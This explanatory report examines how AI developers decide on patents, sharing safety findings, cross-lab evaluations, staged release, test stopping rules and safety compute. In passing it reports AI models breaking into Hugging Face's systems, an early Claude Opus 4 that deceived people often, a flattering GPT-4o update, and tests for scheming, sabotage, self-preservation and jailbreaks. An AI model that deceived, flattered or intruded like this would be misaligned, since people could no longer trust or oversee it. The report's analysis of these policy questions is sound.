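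In Syracuse University College of Law's *Professor Shubha Ghosh Discusses OpenAI’s Recent Patent Pledge*, the law professor says it is unclear whether OpenAI's patent pledge is legally binding. Ghosh notes that OpenAI can still enforce its copyrights, trade secrets and contracts. Those protect its source code and forbid distillation, so OpenAI gave up little that it needs. A start-up would be unwise to treat the pledge as a free licence.

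Defensive patents can still be worth buying. Suppose a developer has a 5 percent chance each year that a competitor will sue it for $50 million, and owning patents it could use to countersue would halve that chance. The patents would save $1.25 million a year on average. If 50 of them cost $50,000 each, they would pay for themselves in two years.

Defensive patents do not protect a company against a plaintiff that sells nothing the patents cover. Robert (2026) reports in *Should we expect a wave of AI patent cases?* that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has filed three patent lawsuits against cloud companies since May 2026, two against Microsoft and one against Amazon. Neither company can countersue over cloud services, because the university does not sell them. The latest suit concerns a chip design that Microsoft uses in its data centres and has made open source. Publishing a design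 lets anyone, including a patent owner, check it for infringement.

AI developers face similar claims. Quinn (2026) reports in *OpenAI Sued Over AI Patents Covering Retrieval, Personalization and Content Generation* that Many Worlds 2T Innovations has sued OpenAI over five patents. In November 2026 a Texas company sued Anthropic over patents on attention, according to Law360's *Anthropic Accused Of Infringing AI Attention Patents*. These claims are unproven, and many such cases end in a settlement or with the court rejecting the patent. But a claim that covered attention itself could affect every large language model, and keeping Claude's training secret would not protect Anthropic from it.

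Smaller companies have begun to use patents against direct rivals. AI.Law, which makes legal drafting software, sued its competitor Eve Legal. Eve replied that the patent covers little more than using ordinary AI tools to draft legal documents, according to Law360's *Eve Legal Says AI.Law Doc Drafting Patent Invalid*. A similar argument defeated Recentive.

Patents may matter more for the hardware that AI runs on. Chips stay useful for longer than most training methods, and a rival can buy one and take it apart. Lawyers interviewed about the MIT cases expect AI and data centres to bring a wave of lawsuits, as Wi-Fi and smartphones did. Patent disputes over one common type of memory chip more than doubled in American federal courts in 2025. Lawyers who handle such cases have an interest in predicting more of them, but the money now going into data centres makes the prediction plausible.

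So far, patents look more like a legal expense than a source of revenue for the developers of the most capable models. None of these developers is known to have used a patent to keep a rival's model off the market. A company deciding whether to invest in a new training method should therefore consider mainly how many months of lead the method is likely to give it. It should count a patent only as protection against lawsuits unless it can explain how it would detect copying.

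## Whether to share safety findings with rivals

A company usually gains by keeping a cheaper training method secret, but keeping a safety method secret may hurt it, because a rival without that method could have an accident that harms the whole industry. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that some technology and government leaders renewed calls for curbs on AI in general after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. American nuclear power companies feared the same effect after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and within nine months they had set up an institute to evaluate their plants and share lessons.

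An accident at one company does not always hurt its rivals. After Cruise's 2023 crash, California suspended Cruise's permits but let Waymo keep driving. A company deciding whether to share a safety method has to estimate how much a rival's accident would harm its own business.

### When sharing pays

Giving a rival a safety method is profitable if

**fall in the rival's risk × (harm to the company − profit gained from the rival's exit) > advantage given up**

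Suppose the invented company and its identical rival both plan to release now. The company has a training method that cuts the chance of a fault from 10 to 5 percent without delaying the launch. Suppose also that an accident at the rival would cost the company $300 million through stricter rules and lost trust. The accident would also remove the company's only competitor in the second period. That is worth $50 million to the company if its own model is safe, or $47.5 million on average given its 5 percent chance of a fault.

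Sharing the method is therefore worth 5 percent of $252.5 million, or $12.6 million. If the company could earn $10 million by keeping the method and attracting customers who want the safer model, it would do slightly better to share. It would do better to keep the method if a rival's accident would cost the company less than about $250 million. If the accident would cost it less than $47.5 million, the company would profit on balance and have no financial reason to help prevent it.

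The public would gain more from sharing than the company would. In the earlier example, an accident at a rival with half the market would do about $1.5 billion of harm, so sharing the method avoids $75 million of expected harm. A company that could earn $20 million from exclusive use would still keep the method to itself.

If the rival relies on the new method and cuts its other safety work, its risk might fall only to 8 percent. Sharing would then be worth $5 million to the company, which is less than the advantage it gives up.

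Sharing is much more valuable to a company if it helps prevent a catastrophe that would destroy every developer. For a company worth $500 billion, lowering the chance of such a disaster by 0.01 percentage points is worth $50 million. Unlike the decision to hurry in Tan's race model, the decision to share depends on the size of the disaster, because the shared method makes the disaster less likely.

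### Letting the other company pay

These calculations assume that somebody has already paid for the research. A company that uses the method saves about $35 million, mostly in expected liability. If the other company uses it too, each benefits by about $48 million.

If the research costs $40 million, a company that pays for it and shares the result gains $8 million, while a rival that waits for the result gains $48 million. Each would rather wait, but if both do, nobody develops the method. If the research costs $60 million, neither company would pay for it alone, although each would gain $18 million if they split the cost.

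Splitting the cost of the research is difficult because the companies cannot know in advance what it will find. Regular exchanges of findings can partly replace a contract, since the others can stop sharing with a company that never contributes.

### Testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. This was an easy way to cooperate because neither had to reveal its training methods or postpone a launch. The companies relaxed some safeguards that operate outside the models so that the tests would measure the models' own behaviour.

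OpenAI (2025) published its half of the joint evaluation as *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise*, which compares Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with four OpenAI models.

| What OpenAI tested | What it found |
|---|---|
| Following the developer's instructions when a user tries to override them | The Claude models did best, slightly ahead of OpenAI's o3 |
| Resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards | The Claude models did less well than o3 and o4-mini |
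| Avoiding made-up facts | The Claude models refused up to 70 percent of questions, while o3 and o4-mini refused fewer but made up more |
| Avoiding scheming, such as deceiving people to reach a goal | o3 and Sonnet 4 did best, and Opus 4 and o4-mini did worse |

Anthropic tested for flattery, sabotage, self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that no model seemed seriously misaligned, but that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, including making drugs. Anthropic also found that o3 was better aligned than its own models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*.

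OpenAI warned against using the results for exact comparisons. In one test, it replayed conversations that human testers had designed to defeat particular OpenAI models, so Claude could resist all of them and still have weaknesses that nobody had looked for.

The exchange probably changed few decisions. OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched its existing research priorities, although some scenarios, such as those about whistleblowing, were less familiar. The models were already on sale, and OpenAI had launched GPT-5 before it published the results, which made the faults in its older models less embarrassing. Testing each other's models before release would be more useful, but each company would then see what its rival was about to launch.

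### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded non-profit, gives competitors a more regular way to exchange findings. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They signed a voluntary information-sharing agreement in March 2025, after working out its scope with their lawyers and technical experts, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

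The agreement covers flaws such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to steal a model, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) explains that members may use what they receive only for safety and security. For example, a company could use a rival's collection of jailbreaks to train its model to refuse them, but not to make the model better at coding. If members obey this restriction, they lose less of their advantage when they share.

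The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that members have exchanged safety protocols, collections of jailbreaks and information about security flaws. The Forum credits these exchanges with concrete improvements, but it doesn't quantify them or say how much each member contributed. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether some members mostly wait for others to do the work.

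The Forum also excludes some developers whose accidents could hurt its members, including xAI and the leading Chinese companies. Sharing does the most good when the recipient has a high risk of an accident, but a careless developer may have little to offer in return. The Forum plans to try exchanges with nonmember companies, starting with other developers of advanced models.

Members have also cooperated to protect their revenue. *Frontier Model Forum: AI Geopolitical Risk Just Got Real*, relaying a Bloomberg report from April 2026, describes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google using the Forum to share ways of detecting Chinese companies that copy their models through distillation. Each company benefits directly from blocking this copying, so it has a reason to cooperate even if it cares little about the public.

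### Free tools and licences

Companies also share some safety tools publicly. Anthropic released Petri, its automated auditing program, as open-source software in October 2025. Petri runs on Inspect, a testing framework that the British government's AI Security Institute had released the year before. Government funding for shared tools avoids the free-rider problem because a government doesn't have to worry about which company benefits most.

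Research published for free can help a specific competitor. In a study described on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, participants in the company's fellowship programme and researchers at Thinking Machines Lab wrote more than 300,000 scenarios that forced models to choose between competing principles. They found contradictions and ambiguities in OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, which OpenAI could correct without paying for the study.

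No leading developer is known to have charged a rival for a patent licence on a safety method, but the licences on free safety tools differ. OpenAI released its gpt-oss-safeguard models, which check text against a safety policy, under the Apache licence. That licence lets users rely on any patents the software needs, but they lose this permission if they sue over patents in the software. The licence for Meta's Llama Guard, which also screens text, requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users, including Meta's largest rivals, to ask Meta's permission.

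### Reasons to withhold a finding

A jailbreak that works on one model often works on others, so publishing it before rivals have fixed their models helps attackers as well as developers. Sharing it privately gives developers time to respond, although a leak becomes more likely as more people know about it.

A method that makes a model safer may also make it more capable, as training on human feedback did. A rival that receives such a method has fewer accidents, but it becomes a stronger competitor and may develop dangerous abilities sooner. Gan finds an exception in an ideal case where every developer publishes its capability findings immediately. No developer can get ahead, so they all slow to the pace they would choose together. Real companies publish late and keep some research private, and their findings also reach foreign rivals. A company that published alone would give up its lead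 without getting others to slow down.

Legal risk gives a company another reason not to share safety findings. A report that a chatbot encourages self-harm could help rivals avoid the same fault, but it could also help a plaintiff prove that the company knew about the fault. A LessWrong discussion, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, suggests that a company's lawyers and publicity staff may let researchers tell other developers about findings they would not approve for publication.

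The Frontier Model Forum warns that information sharing quickly loses its value if companies fear penalties, lawsuits or competitive harm. It recommends that taking part in an exchange not create a duty to report to regulators. That is reasonable if the rule protects only the act of sharing. If companies could avoid reporting an accident by first discussing it at the Forum, regulators would learn less than they do now.

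### Restricted disclosure of cryptographic weaknesses

In December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. While testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet. The companies told the US government and restricted access to the findings. They are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public.

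The National Security Agency announced on December 2 that leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some systems now in use, according to PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026). The agency urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics and was designed to resist quantum computers.

Anthropic had been much more open in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes attacks on HAWK, a proposed way of signing digital documents, and on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected a system in use, so publishing them let other researchers check the work without exposing anyone's data.

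Secrecy protects systems in use only until somebody else finds the weakness. If attackers discover it at a yearly rate *h*, and replacing the vulnerable systems takes T years, then

**chance that attackers find it in time = 1 − exp(−h × T)**

If attackers would take two years on average to find the weakness (h = 0.5), they have an 86 percent chance of finding it before a four-year replacement is complete, and a 22 percent chance if the replacement takes six months. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended, but they cannot replace those of every bank or hospital. It is unclear whether the two companies found the same weaknesses, but they made their discoveries within months of each other, which suggests that others could soon make similar ones.

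Restricting the details also made it harder for outsiders to judge the danger. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings rattled markets, and that the companies and the government then coordinated their statements. Independent researchers still can't check the claim that there is no immediate threat.

Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that cryptography became strong through open attempts to break it, and that nobody can assume discoveries will stay within one country or a few AI companies. Slowing legitimate research would therefore leave adversaries free to find the same weaknesses. The article discloses that Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells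 encryption products.

The case for continuing the research is strongest if adversaries are close behind. When models with downloadable weights trail the leaders by six or seven months in cybersecurity, stopping the leaders' research would delay widespread access to such abilities only briefly, if at all, and defenders would not know what to repair in the meantime. The case is weaker if the leading companies cannot keep their findings or models secure, because an attacker could then steal a discovery that would otherwise have taken years. Anthropic and OpenAI say they have tightened security around their most capable models.

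### Why companies publish safety research

Publishing safety research can prevent accidents, and it can also help a company hire researchers and persuade regulators. In June, the Frontier Model Forum's executive director cited its information-sharing system as an achievement in testimony to a congressional subcommittee (Meserole, 2026). In September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned their own standards body without government oversight. The companies have reason to show lawmakers that they can regulate themselves.

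OpenAI and Anthropic were also trying to win over investors while assuring governments that their models were safe, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). None of this shows that their concern is insincere, since a company that cared deeply about safety would also describe its work to Congress and use that work to recruit.

Publishing a safety finding is stronger evidence that a company cares about safety when the finding hurts the company. Anthropic's report that o3 was better aligned than its own models is a small example, though admitting a weakness can also make a company's other claims more believable. Sharing findings privately would be stronger evidence than a blog post because it earns less publicity, but outsiders could judge it only if the Forum revealed how much each member contributes.

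An auditor could also compare what a company publishes with what it finds. Suppose a company completes 100 safety studies, 40 of them with unfavourable results, and publishes 30 favourable studies and five unfavourable ones. Readers would see unfavourable results in 14 percent of the published studies, compared with 40 percent of all the studies completed. Some of the unpublished studies might help attackers, so the auditor would have to check why the company withheld each one.

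Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies that signed the White House accord have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, but have set no date for the auditors to finish. The auditors could make this comparison only if the companies let them see unpublished research.

Companies probably share safety findings with rivals out of both self-interest and concern for safety. A company's motives matter most when sharing stops being profitable, because one interested only in profit would then keep its findings to itself.

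## A worked investment case, including staged release

A manager who wants the invented company's board to pay for the three-month test has to show that it beats the alternatives. The company expects to earn $60 million by releasing now and $66 million, before the cost of the test, by testing first. Choi and colleagues consider only these two choices and a third, which is never to release the model. Most developers can also use staged release, giving the model to a few users first and widening access as evidence comes in.

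### Releasing to a tenth of users first

The company could sell to 10 percent of users for the first three months, then to everyone unless it has found a fault. Suppose it would find an existing fault during those months 90 percent of the time, more often than the test does, because customers use the model in ways testers did not think of. If harm is proportional to the number of users, a fault in the first stage does a tenth of the damage it would do in a full release.

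| Part of the calculation | Arithmetic | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Sales to the first users | 90% × 10% × $100 million | $9 million |
| Harm among the first users | 10% × 10% × $1.2 billion | −$12 million |
| Sales to everyone in the second period | 90% × $100 million | $90 million |
| Harm from faults the first stage missed | 10% × 10% × $1.2 billion | −$12 million |
| **Total** | | **$75 million** |

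The company loses $3 million on average in the first stage, but it saves $12 million by missing half as many faults as it would with the test.

If one user can cause the full harm, a faulty model costs the company $1.2 billion no matter how few people have access to it. Expected sales are still $99 million, but the expected harm is $120 million, so staged release has an expected loss of $21 million.

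Staged release helps against the gravest misuse only if the company can discover the fault that allows it before anyone succeeds, for example by noticing failed attempts. Someone who wants a model's help with a biological weapon needs only one account, and the number of victims does not depend on how many other customers the company has. If the attacker is not among the first users, the first stage passes without incident and the attack follows the wider release.

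A real model could have either kind of fault. Staged release is worth less than testing before release if more than about 9 percent of serious faults would let one user cause the full harm.

The 90 percent detection rate may also be too high. In April 2025, OpenAI tried an update to GPT-4o on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway, then withdrew it within days because the model flattered people excessively. The first users had not complained because many people enjoy flattery.

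*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) examines how large the first group should be when harm is proportional to the number of users. In its model, the chance of learning about a fault rises quickly with the first few users and more slowly after that. A developer releases to everyone at once if it expects to profit from the first period, and starts with a limited group if it expects a loss. The invented company expects to lose $30 million in the first period of a full release, so it should start with a limited group. If the chance of a fault were below about 7.7 percent, it would expect a profit and should release to everyone.

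Their formula can be fitted to the invented company by assuming that a full release always reveals a fault and a 10 percent release does so 90 percent of the time:

**chance of finding a fault = (share of users)^0.046**

The best first group is then 17 percent of users, but it is worth only about $0.6 million more than a 10 percent group. Even a 1 percent group would be worth $67 million. With the earlier figures for public harm and consumer benefit, the best group for society is about 10 percent. Guerreiro and colleagues also find that developers choose larger groups than is best for society, because they ignore harm to others and tend to be optimistic about the risks.

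Who gets access to a new system can matter more than how many people get it. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models giving a new system to people who defend computers before attackers can use it. Whether this helps depends on how much better the new system is than the one attackers already have, rather than on its absolute capability. For Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview, the paper's analysis supports early access for defenders across the range of costs it examines.

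That head start is worth less if attackers can find a substitute or defenders are slow to repair their systems, as *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out. Downloadable models soon catch up in cybersecurity, so extending the head start much beyond half a year would add little benefit for defenders.

Checking users' identities could also reduce the danger from a single attacker. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) estimates the expected harm from cyberattacks under different kinds of access. For the most advanced models in June 2026, it finds public access too dangerous even with strong safeguards. Access for trusted customers could be acceptable if independent audits confirmed that the identity checks, monitoring and other protections worked. Only internal use clearly met its standard. The inputs are assumptions meant to be replaced with data, so the ranking of access types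 is more useful than the dollar amounts.

### Adding costs, sales and a rival

The test costs $2.6 million, and a clean result might earn $4.5 million in extra sales. If watching the first users of a staged release also costs $2.6 million, including these amounts makes testing first worth $67.9 million and staged release worth $72.4 million, compared with $60 million for releasing now. Neither the cost nor the sales gain changes the order of the three choices.

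The next table changes one assumption at a time. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Change | Release now | Test first | Staged release | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.0 | 67.9 | 72.4 | Staged release |
| One user can cause the full harm | 60.0 | 67.9 | −23.6 | Test first |
| Chance of a fault is 5%, not 10% | 130.0 | 85.2 | 89.9 | Release now |
| Chance of a fault is 20% | −80.0 | 33.4 | 37.4 | Staged release |
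| An accident costs the company $800 million | 100.0 | 75.9 | 80.4 | Release now |
| The test catches 95% of faults | 60.0 | 85.9 | 72.4 | Test first |
| The first users reveal 70% of faults | 60.0 | 67.9 | 48.4 | Test first |
| The company publishes the weights | −60.0 | 67.9 | Not possible | Test first |
| A rival tests first | 35.2 | 35.5 | 36.5 | Staged release |
| A rival releases now | 34.5 | 23.5 | 24.8 | Release now |

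Seven of the nine changes reverse the decision, and none is far-fetched. The two rows with a rival assume that an early entrant keeps 70 percent of the market and that a staged release is too small to win that advantage. With a staged release, the company therefore splits the market evenly with a rival that tests and gets 30 percent against a rival that releases now.

Compared with releasing now, staged release leaves the company $1.4 million better off if the rival tests, but $9.7 million worse off if the rival releases now. The company should choose staged release only if it thinks the rival is less than about 12 percent likely to release now.

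### Inputs to estimate and inputs to guess

The company can estimate the direct costs, the sales lost to delay, the share of planted faults the test detects and, if it has enough potential customers, how much a clean result would raise sales. It mostly has to guess the chance of a fault, the cost of an accident, how much of the market an early entrant keeps and what the rival will do. Its own history may not help much in estimating the chance of a fault. If three of its last 20 models had serious faults, the best estimate is 15 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 3 to 38 percent. The company should release now if the chance is 3 percent, but should not release at all if it is 38 percent.

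The manager should therefore show the board the best estimate and the values at which the decision changes. In the case in the table's first row, releasing now becomes the best choice if the chance of a fault is below 8.8 percent or an accident would cost less than about $1.05 billion. Testing first becomes the best choice if the first users would reveal fewer than 86 percent of faults. A board may find it easier to judge whether an accident would cost more than $1 billion than to agree on an exact cost.

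### Shortening the delay

If the company could finish half of the test before the model was ready, without missing more faults, the value of testing first would rise from $66 million to $111 million before costs. That $45 million gain is much larger than any plausible saving on testers' fees.

Companies can test a model during training. Under the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), companies should evaluate their most capable models throughout development and use. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin explains that companies run lighter evaluations at set points early on and a full assessment before release. A template from the testing organisation METR (2025) adds safety margins in case a model's abilities grow between tests.

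Anthropic tested several versions of Claude Opus 4 while training it in 2025. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, advised against releasing an early version because it deceived people so often. Anthropic had time to improve the model, and its own tests of the final version gave much better results. Apollo's early test was a useful warning, but it could not show that the changes had worked, because Apollo did not formally assess the final version.

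Automation can shorten the remaining tests. In its first published trial, Anthropic's auditing program Petri tested 14 models in 111 scenarios, which would have taken people far longer. But such a program mostly explores the scenarios its users give it, and the separate AI model that scores the results can make mistakes. Before a company replaces its human testers with a program, it should plant faults and check that the program finds as many as the testers do.

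A company can also reuse results from an earlier version. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, it judged the model too similar to Opus 4 to need a full new evaluation, though it repeated many of the automated tests. The EU code allows similar reuse. A speaker in the talk *The EU Code of Practice* gave the example of a company that releases three sizes of one model. If the company shows that the largest is safe and protects the others in a similar way, the smaller ones need little further work. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company can also skip outside evaluation for a model that is "similarly safe" to one that already complies.

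Reusing test results is risky if each version inherits them from the one before, as happened with medical devices. The GPT-4o update was only a revision of a model already on sale, yet it had a fault that the original did not have to the same degree. A company could limit the risk by comparing each version with the last fully tested one and always repeating the tests for the most expensive faults.

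Outside evaluators can start sooner if they have already agreed on contracts, security and access. In May 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the centre had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often give the centre versions with weaker safeguards, so that it can measure abilities a model might otherwise refuse to show.

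These agreements focus on national security, so they don't replace tests for faults such as bad medical advice. The centre's independence is also in doubt because its staff now report informally to the White House, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

Secrecy is another limit. The government's confidential framework for voluntary tests covers models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The government has refused to give key documents about the framework to a non-profit that had sued for them (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). A company cannot use a test to reassure customers who are not allowed to know what it covered.

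### Which budget should pay

The product team should usually pay for a test of its own product, because the team gets most of the benefit. Tools that will be reused for later models belong in a shared budget, or each team will wait for another to buy them. For a large developer, deciding who gives up chips for this work is harder than deciding who pays.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks whether extra computing power for safety research should come from serving customers or from research on new abilities. In the model, a developer starts with 50 percent of its computing power in research on new abilities, 45 percent in serving customers and 5 percent in safety research. Over 18 months, it advances from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A regulator wants to lower that chance without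 reducing customers' services over the period by more than 11.5 percent of what they would otherwise have received.

Taking chips from customers reduces their services immediately but does not delay new abilities. If the chips come from capability research instead, safety researchers have more time before each new ability arrives. At the allocation Gan examines, this reduces the danger by 25 percent more than taking chips from customers, for the same amount of extra safety computing. But customers then wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research frees up when it finishes.

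The cheaper source depends on how many of those chips customers can use. Gan assumes that the value of services grows with the square root of the computing power behind them, so that

**customers' gain when research finishes = √(share afterwards ÷ share before) − 1**

After chips are set aside for the extra safety work, 35.2 percent of the computing power is left for customers. If their share could jump to 95 percent when research finished, the value of their services would rise by 64 percent. Delaying research would postpone that large gain, so the chips for safety should come from customers. If their share could return only to 45 percent, the gain would be 13 percent, and some of the chips should come from capability research too. The two options break even at a gain of 34 percent, which corresponds to a customer share of 63.5 percent.

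By diverting chips from serving customers, the developer can raise safety's share of computing power from 5 to 14.8 percent for all 18 months, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent. Doing most of the safety work early lowers it to 51 percent with the same loss to customers. On that schedule, safety starts with more than a third of the computing power and falls back to 5 percent by the time the models' ability reaches the halfway point. Starting early helps because the knowledge gained protects against every later danger, and because customers lose less while models are weaker and chips fewer. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 25 percent, the same approach lowers it to 14 percent.

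The answer about where the chips should come from is less stable than the advice to start early. If capability research uses more than 64 percent of computing power, it should give up chips regardless of how many customers could use later. Gan calculates from Anthropic's prospectus that at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers, which suggests the chips should come from research. But that figure includes free users and internal use, so research's share could be below 64 percent. The answer also changes if the value of extra services falls faster or slower than the square root implies, and the square root is Gan's assumption.

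Gan also reports that Anthropic used about 6 percent of its research compute for safety in one week of 2026. Few such figures are published, but one week at one company is weak evidence about the industry.

### Rules for stopping a test

A company under pressure to launch may keep checking its test results and stop testing when it likes them. This makes errors more likely even if everyone is honest. If testers check the results at five evenly spaced points and stop at the first positive result, a statistical test's chance of a false positive rises from 5 percent to about 14 percent.

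*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) uses a method Stuart Pocock developed for medical trials. It makes each check stricter to keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5 percent. With five checks, each would allow a false alarm about 1.6 percent of the time. *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (Holmes and Walker, 2026) describes how to check without a fixed schedule. After each result, testers calculate how likely the full test would be to find a problem if the remaining results came from a model without one. They stop early if that probability passes a limit they set beforehand.

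The invented company could instead use an older method from the statistician Abraham Wald. Suppose the company would accept a model that fails once in 10,000 requests but not one that fails once in 1,000, and it tolerates a 5 percent chance of either mistake. It can pass the model after about 3,270 answers without a failure. Each failure adds about 2,560 answers to that requirement, and the company rejects the model if two failures occur within roughly the first 1,840 answers. At $2 a trial, a pass without failures would cost about $6,500.

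The company also needs a time limit for testing, because testers can always find something else to try. Another week of testing costs $6.9 million in expected sales, while each percentage point of extra detection saves $1.2 million in expected liability. The extra week is therefore worthwhile only if it raises the detection rate by at least about 6 points.

Testers usually find the easiest faults first. If the detection rate rises quickly at the start and reaches 80 percent after 13 weeks, following

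**detection rate after t weeks = 1 − exp(−t ÷ 8.1)**

then the company should stop after about six weeks, when the rate is about 52 percent. Testing first would be worth $81 million before costs, which is more than either the full three-month test or staged release. The best time for society to stop would be about eight weeks.

The board should also decide before testing begins which results would block a release. The EU code requires companies to define unacceptable levels of risk in advance, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). If they waited until launch, they could more easily convince themselves that whatever the tests found was acceptable.

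A staged release needs a similar rule for letting in more users. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies how to regulate a company that knows things the regulator cannot see, cares too little about harm, and cannot undo an expansion. It finds that the best protection against the worst case is a limit on how fast the company may expand, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. The company can still go slower, and has reason to if it privately expects bad news. A board could set the same kind of limit for its product team, for example by allowing the number of users to double each month at most and lowering that limit after any serious incident.
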